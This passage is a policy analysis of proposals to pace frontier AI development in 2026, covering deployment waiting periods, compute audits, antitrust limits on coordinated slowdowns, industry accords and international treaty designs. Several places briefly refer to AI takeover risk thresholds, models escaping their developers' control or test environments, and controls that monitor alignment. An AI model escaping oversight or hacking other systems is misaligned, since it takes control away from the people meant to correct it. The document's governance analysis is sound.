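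A company could also improve its models in steps too small to trigger the rule. Suppose the rule applies to any model that scores at least five points higher than the last one, and the company trains a series of models that each score four points higher than the one before. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes closing this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model in the series would then be eight points ahead and would have to wait.

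Amodei's fifth principle is much harder to check than the length of a wait, because someone has to judge whether safety has improved enough to match a model's capabilities. The AI Futures Project once described a possible system in which independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and a company could continue only while its estimate stayed below roughly 1% a month. The project admits that this limit is enormously high by aviation standards, and it now argues against starting with this kind of rule. Companies would certainly put pressure on the assessors.

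### Can evaluators verify compliance?

To check that a company has observed a waiting period, evaluators need to know when the model was ready and what the company then did with it. Under Annawang's proposal, the company would establish when the model was ready by sending an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, so the company couldn't later pass off a newer model as the one that had completed the waiting period. During that period, which would be 10 days at first and perhaps rise to 90, staff could use the model only for safety testing. They could continue training it, and in an emergency the auditor could release one named version early.

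A hash can't show what the company does on other computers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any pacing rule can fail if a company does forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore need records of all the company's computing, including how long each job ran, on which chips, with which model and for what purpose.

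Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could get around a basic version of such records. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's compute, a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 could still hide the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. It could do a lot of research with those chips, but far less than it could do openly without a rule. It is also easier to check a few large American companies that admit evaluators than a state that does not.

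METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders with good access can learn a great deal. But Anthropic consented to that access and decided what to redact. Under a mandatory system, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluators, pay them and decide what they may publish.

### Slow down or stop?

Häggström compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, he raised the 50 to 85. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the 60 to 90 days unless competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid or delay it, whatever others do. He supports a campaign called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness.

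In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports the proposals on state laws and liability but rejects the theory behind them. Amodei believes that with the right choices companies can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz describes this as the view that "operational excellence" and moderate caution are enough, and thinks Amodei asserts it without argument. He also criticises what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices help it to recruit and so push other companies to adopt them. This works best if Anthropic stays near the front of AI development, which encourages its rivals to go faster too. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

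Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits in medicine and elsewhere. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so he thinks a long American pause would give up the lead. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe they couldn't.

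Lifland accepts the worry about China but wants the United States to pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work would probably solve it, pacing makes sense and a full stop would waste the benefits of AI. If it would take ten years, waiting a few months would make little difference.

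A single company that stopped would not directly delay the frontier by much. If its closest rival is three months behind and keeps racing, the frontier would reach each new level at most three months later. Häggström's proposal therefore depends on whether stopping would change what the company's rivals do. In an assurance game, a large and visible sacrifice could persuade them that it was safe to slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would take the lead.

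Anthropic could find out which game the companies are playing, at less risk to itself, by publicly promising to adopt the 60-day wait as soon as named rivals accept the same rule and the same evaluators. If they refused, Anthropic would lose nothing. Antitrust law might limit such promises between companies.

### What pacing does to a lead

When only the leader waits, its lead shrinks. If each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about 7 days per generation, or 42 days over six generations, which would cut a three-month lead to about seven weeks. When every company waits equally long, the companies stay in the same order and the lead stays at three months, but the gap in capability is smaller than it would have been at full speed.

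A waiting period could also reverse the usual gap between internal and public models. If a company may sell a new model at once but must wait 60 days to use it for its own research, outsiders could use it for research first. Rivals could even use it to improve their own models, which would help them catch up, much as Jeremy Howard suggested. This would not happen if the rule also barred customers from using the new model for AI research. It is also not happening at Anthropic now, because the company has paused general releases.

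Caps on research compute can leave more compute for serving customers. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. This should lower prices and spread the use of AI. But a cap also makes it harder for a smaller company to catch up. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research. Today, a company with 50 units can match that by using 80% of its compute for research. Under a 15% cap, the larger company could use 15 units for research and the smaller one only 7.5. SB 27 would partly avoid this, because it applies only to developers that have trained a very large model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year.

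## Agreements among companies and the risk of protecting incumbents

Anthropic did not break competition law when it decided to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, because it made the decision alone. If it had agreed with OpenAI and Google DeepMind that all three would wait, a court might have treated the agreement as a cartel.

Such agreements are legally suspect because they can be very profitable. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that spending, each saves $5 billion a year without losing customers to the other, but customers wait longer for better products.

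### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans every "conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has the same form as an agreement to limit output, since competitors promise one another not to develop or release products.

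A safety standard normally states what a product must do and leaves companies free to compete at doing it, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development holds back even a company whose model passes every test. Courts also look at who wrote a standard and who gains from it. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping around electrical wires, had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association's code was about safety.

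Sincere concern for safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition is good for the public. Although AI companies can't count on it, Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them.

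The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract, the risk is high. In a third version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a shared contract, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

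Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 each a month for a year, the loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the agreement.

### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) says the possible victims are paid subscribers.

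The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' supportive replies as the acceptance. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

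The case looks difficult to win on this evidence. Praising a rival's idea doesn't commit a company to following it, and American companies are allowed to lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but its value depends largely on what the companies were working on. Sharing a test for bioweapons knowledge is very different from agreeing on a training schedule. The plaintiffs also have to show that an agreement slowed something they paid for, which will be hard because Google announced a large improvement in Gemini's abilities two months later. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though, because company lawyers have to plan for years of litigation.

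### European law

An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU's market, and its list of examples includes agreements to limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

An agreement to slow a technology can violate competition law even if it doesn't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on details such as the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The agreement let the three companies avoid competing to make cars cleaner than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A court might see an agreement among AI companies differently, because the carmakers were holding back a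 safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous.

Article 101 also allows an exception under four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict companies no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement to share safety tests could probably meet all four, but a speed limit covering every frontier company would have difficulty meeting the last one.

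### Legal ways to coordinate

Companies can cooperate on some safety work under existing law. A 1984 statute requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and, if the ventures register, limits damages to actual losses. Anthropic and OpenAI could rely on it to study deception in models together. However, it doesn't protect promises to restrict the members' other research, which pacing would require. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

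For anything riskier, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would reassure executives, but the department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue. General guidance can also change. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry about replacing them. Lawfare suggests new guidance that would promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

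The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this section in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. It is usually used to increase production, so using it to slow production would be new, and somebody would certainly challenge it. Such an agreement would also need a president who wants a slowdown, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

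Congress could instead pass an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

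For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Most also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another did not want agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, because they might then have to weigh every other social goal.

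A binding rule would remove most of the problem. If a law required every company to wait 60 days, the companies would have no need to agree with one another. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely to be adopted soon. California's pacing bill, SB 27, takes this approach.

### Amodei and Altman on waiting for permission

Amodei wrote in a September essay that some kinds of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Days before the essay, OpenAI had said it would work with other frontier companies with or without government support.

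Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Altman is right that companies can compare monitoring systems or admit outside evaluators without an exemption, and Anthropic admitted evaluators without waiting for anyone. But a joint limit on how fast models improve is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, so Amodei's caution about it makes sense. A slowdown limited to clearly legal steps would therefore consist mostly of separate decisions, which each company could reverse on its own.

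At least one large company doesn't want to join a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has pushed back against the idea. In the assurance game described earlier, a single prominent refusal can make the others race.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They committed to four layers of control over frontier models:

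1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and check that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

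None of the reported terms limits the pace of AI development. A company could pass every audit while its models improved twice as fast as before. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

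Still, the accord could make pacing easier later. The controls cover training as well as release. Auditors will therefore have to learn how each company builds its models, and a future speed limit would need people with that knowledge.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A president's approval doesn't make such meetings immune from antitrust law. Oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme, but in 1940 the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The six companies can probably discuss how to stop a model from escaping a test environment, but agreeing on when to train the next model would carry a much larger antitrust risk.

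### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

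Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that Anthropic's version made models much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

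Requiring proof of an imminent risk works particularly badly for pacing. A model that doubles the speed of AI research may be dangerous because of what its successors will do in a year, and a court could reasonably decide that this risk is not imminent. But officials can abuse a power to block models. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company had good reason to want a judge involved.

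The draft would also have overridden, or preempted, state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Companies usually defend preemption by pointing out that 50 different sets of rules are costly, especially for small businesses. If each state's rules took $100,000 of legal work a year, all 50 would cost $5 million, a quarter of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million. This argument is weaker when state laws exempt small companies. According to Amodei, California's SB 53 exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

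Opponents of preemption also worry that, because states have acted while Congress has not, a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones and then stay in place for years. Preempting state disclosure and evaluation rules would also make it harder for a state to enforce its own speed limit, because its officials need to know what companies are doing. Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

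### Three ways to slow down, with numbers

Suppose a leader at level 6 and a follower at level 0 each advance one level a month, so the leader is six months ahead. The table shows their positions a year later under different rules. Lead time is how long the follower would then need, at its new speed, to reach the level the leader has reached by that point.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lead time |
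|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 months |
| Both slow to half speed on the same date | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 months |
| Both slow to half speed, but only above level 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 months |
| The leader delays releases by six months but uses its models internally at once | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 months |

*Only the leader slows.* The follower catches up in a year, and two companies share the frontier. If half of the follower's progress came from copying the leader, and that half slowed with the leader, the follower would make 0.75 steps a month and need two years. Either way, this rule reduces concentration more than any other in the table, but it does less for safety. If the follower is a foreign company that no rule covers, it takes the lead after a year and continues at full speed, so the rule delays the frontier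 by only six months.

If both companies slow down on the same date, the follower stays six steps behind, but its lag doubles because it now needs a year instead of six months to cover those six steps. Starting the rule at a capability level works better. The follower can continue at full speed until it reaches level 6, which halves the gap and keeps its lag at six months.

Rules that apply to every company are harder on small ones because compliance has fixed costs. If audits, security and legal advice cost each company $20 million a year, they take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $40 billion, 5% at one that earns $400 million, and half at one that earns $40 million. The smallest company might give up on frontier research or sell itself to one of the others.

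In the last row, only releases slow. The leader uses its unreleased models to make 1.5 steps a month while the follower still makes one, so the gap doubles to 12 steps. But the leader's best public model is six months old, at level 15, so outsiders see a gap of only three. Anyone who measured concentration from public models would conclude that it had halved. Customers would also wait longer for better models, and the follower would have no recent public model to learn from.

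Anthropic's pause on general releases is, by itself, a case of the last kind. Its 14-day wait and delay of pretraining slow the company too, but probably not by much. The release pause may well be right for safety, but it becomes a problem for concentration if it lasts many months while the company's own researchers keep their access.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said this was damaging start-ups. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to letting the inventors of brand-name drugs write the approval rules for generics. It objects especially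 to a federal power to block models that fail safety tests, which it describes as a restriction on open-source AI.

Critics from other political camps partly share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can help, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. When Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

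Well-meant rules can help large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's 2018 privacy law. Just after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of these changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising. AI companies set back a year by a rule may need much longer to recover.

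Amodei answered the charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models need so much compute, and that open weights merely shift some of the power to whoever owns the most chips. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He also said that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, such as the revenue threshold in SB 53 and stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred kind of pacing would slow the very best models but not the companies that are catching up.

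If Anthropic got that kind of pacing, it would lose part of its lead, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect that lead. But Amodei will adopt the longer waiting period only if competitors do the same, which would preserve the current order among the frontier companies, with Anthropic at or near the top. He argues that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. This may be true, but the condition also suits Anthropic's shareholders.

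Sacks's own position has a similar weakness. Basu reports that Sacks praised the White House accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but the accord also raises the concern about capture. It calls for six of the richest companies in the world to meet regularly and write the industry's standards, with no seat for a start-up or a university.

It is more useful to ask how each rule affects the gap between companies than whether Amodei is sincere. His sincerity would not settle the matter, because he could believe everything he says about the danger and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the remedies that burden Anthropic least.

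### Rules that leave room to catch up

A threshold set at a fixed level of capability exempts followers only for a while. If it starts at today's frontier, a follower six months behind will reach it in six months. A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep exempting followers, but eventually they would have models as dangerous as today's best and no duty to test them.

Two thresholds would solve this. Safety tests would apply to any model that could cause serious harm, whoever made it, while limits on speed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Revenue and spending are easier to check than capability, but a small company with an unusually efficient method could build a very dangerous model and stay below thresholds based on them. A large company could also put its research in a subsidiary with no revenue, so the law should apply these thresholds to the whole corporate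 group.

Compliance costs can also vary with a company's size. If companies paid 0.05% of their revenue for audits, the company in the earlier example with $40 billion in revenue would still pay $20 million, but the one with $40 million would pay only $20,000. A public body could collect the money and assign the auditors, who would then have no reason to compete by being lenient.

Amodei has expressed support for Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. A similar body could employ people who understand AI and give companies a safer place to coordinate than a private meeting. It would also be prone to capture if frontier companies chose its board, so start-ups, academic researchers and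 the public would need enough seats to outvote them.

A rule that aims to slow the race also has to cover internal use. If it covers only sales, a leading company can obey it and still pull further ahead, as in the last row of the table. Amodei's waiting period applies to internal research, so in this respect it is better than a delay in releases. Regulators could strengthen it by letting approved outside researchers use a new model during the wait, for safety work only, so that the company's staff would not be the only people learning what it can do.

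## Agreements among states and how compliance could be checked

American law can't make a Chinese company wait 60 days before using a new model. Amodei supports pacing provided authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. Under that condition, democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A longer slowdown requires an agreement with China, and neither side would keep to it for long if it couldn't tell whether the other was cheating.

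### How long a lead lasts

Let L be the lead in months, and let s be the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one. Each month the follower makes a full month's worth of progress at the old speed and the leader makes only s. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 − s a month, and the lead lasts

L / (1 − s)

months. A six-month lead lasts a year at half speed and two years at three-quarters speed. If the leader stops completely, the lead lasts six months.

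A country that slows down more gently keeps its lead for longer, but the total delay is no greater. In all three cases, the leader has given up exactly six months' worth of progress by the time the follower catches up.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, a lead that would allow one to two years at half speed. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public models, and a lead that size would allow six months. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. No plausible lead would allow that much time, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

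L is also less definite than the formula suggests, because it depends on which capability is measured. In Epoch AI's figures, for instance, open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

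The lead lasts longer if the follower depends on copying the leader. Suppose a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying and slows down along with the leader. The gap then shrinks by only (1 − s)(1 − c) a month, so the lead lasts

L / ((1 − s)(1 − c))

months. With half of the follower's progress copied, a six-month lead at half speed lasts two years instead of one. If all of it were copied, the follower would never catch up. In practice c would fall as the follower got closer, because there would be less left to copy, so these figures are upper limits.

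Nobody has measured c. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that American companies acting alone might slow the frontier almost as much as a global deal would, and much sooner. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models.

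The same essay points out that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. That would preserve the American lead with very little sacrifice, but it would also widen the gap between internal and public models.

### From banning weapons to limiting self-improvement

Amodei's levels of agreement begin with a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. The United States and China would give up little by agreeing to this, since an engineered virus could kill their own citizens. A loose precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could not check each other's compliance, but they had little reason to cheat.

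Joint testing before release would require more of the two governments, which would have to agree on a set of tests and then run them together or exchange the results. A state could still submit a weakened version of its model, and it would never have to submit one that it kept for internal use. Each side would also worry about what the other's testers might learn. China has some reason to distrust American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

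The most ambitious level is a speed limit on self-improvement. This is the only one that would slow the feedback loop directly, and it is the one that would reward cheating most. If an agreement cuts speed to a fraction s, and a state secretly continues at full speed for D months before anyone notices, it gains

D × (1 − s)

months' worth of progress at the old speed. At half speed, inspectors who need six months to notice would let a cheat gain three. A United States six months ahead could absorb that and still be in front. China, starting from behind, has no such cushion, and American cheating would turn a three-month gap into a six-month one. Good verification is therefore worth more to the follower, although American debate usually treats it as protection against China.

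The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version of pacing. Analysts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to serving customers. States might find this easier to agree on, because governments that doubt an intelligence explosion will happen would expect to give up nothing. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Knowing whether a rival has crossed a threshold inside its own laboratories is harder than agreeing on the threshold.

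### What missile treaties could count

Cold War arms control is the usual evidence that hostile powers can limit a dangerous technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. Each side could photograph the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither needed to trust the other's reports.

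AI chips resemble launchers in that they are physical objects, a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines that a satellite can see. A hundred thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

Algorithms are harder to monitor than physical objects. One person can devise a better training method or carry it across a border in a file, and the other side cannot photograph it.

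The 1972 agreement had a similar gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. An agreement that froze the number of chips would likewise encourage countries to get more from each chip. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of equally able AI copies that a fixed amount of compute can run grows about tenfold each year. If that continued, a frozen stock of chips would provide about a hundred times as much AI labour after two years.

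Two other treaties may be better guides. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. Software research looks more like biology than missiles, since the work is small in scale, easy to hide and hard to tell apart from harmless work.

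Chips also differ from missiles economically. A country saves money by giving up a missile, which earns nothing, but it would lose the income from its data centres if it gave up their chips. A ban on chips would therefore be very expensive, which is also an argument for limiting what companies do with chips instead of how many they own.

### A treaty, a threat and a declaration

The strictest of the main proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities while people kept using today's safe applications. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic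 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

The MIRI researchers' treaty is far more detailed than its predecessors. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to draft a moratorium when there were few concrete proposals. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

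*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a counterpart to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by hackers, so a state that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage would expect its rivals to disable its project, and would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist anyway and suggesting how to keep it stable.

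The Manchester Compact is the most recent proposal and the least demanding. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
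- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

| Design | What it limits | Who enforces it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | The scale of training, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Protective action by members, up to military force |
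| MAIM | Any project that could let one state dominate the others | Each rival state, for itself | Sabotage, with a risk of escalation |
| Manchester Compact | No stated level of capability or speed | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

MAIM's great attraction is that it needs no signed agreement, but each state must then judge for itself when a rival has gone too far. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, argues that MAIM would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it, and that it could lead to military escalation. If companies hardened their data centres against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Protecting model weights from theft therefore conflicts with this form of deterrence, because some of the same defences would also block sabotage. Anthropic delayed its next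 training run partly to protect its weights from theft.

The first of Burnham's guardrails may be impossible to meet for the systems that worry him most. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took the guardrail literally would have to stop its companies from building such systems, but that conclusion isn't in the announcement. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could make the Compact more specific.

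Burnham also has to work within an American framework for light-touch regulation that the G20 backed in September 2026. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that even China and Russia supported it. A framework that requires little is easy for every member to sign. Burnham, by contrast, needs the same governments to accept outside checks on their companies, or he will have to settle for an agreement with fewer signatories.

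The three designs would affect concentration very differently. A MIRI treaty would stop leaders as well as followers, so no company could use a research loop to get further ahead. But it would give the US and China most of the say over whether and when development resumed, much as the non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. MAIM would prevent one state from dominating the rest, but only states capable of serious sabotage would have a veto, and it would do nothing about concentration within each state. The Compact is too vague to shift power much. The most useful part for smaller countries may be Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help them evaluate models they can't build.

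### Checking chips, data centres and people

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, starting at the factory. Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

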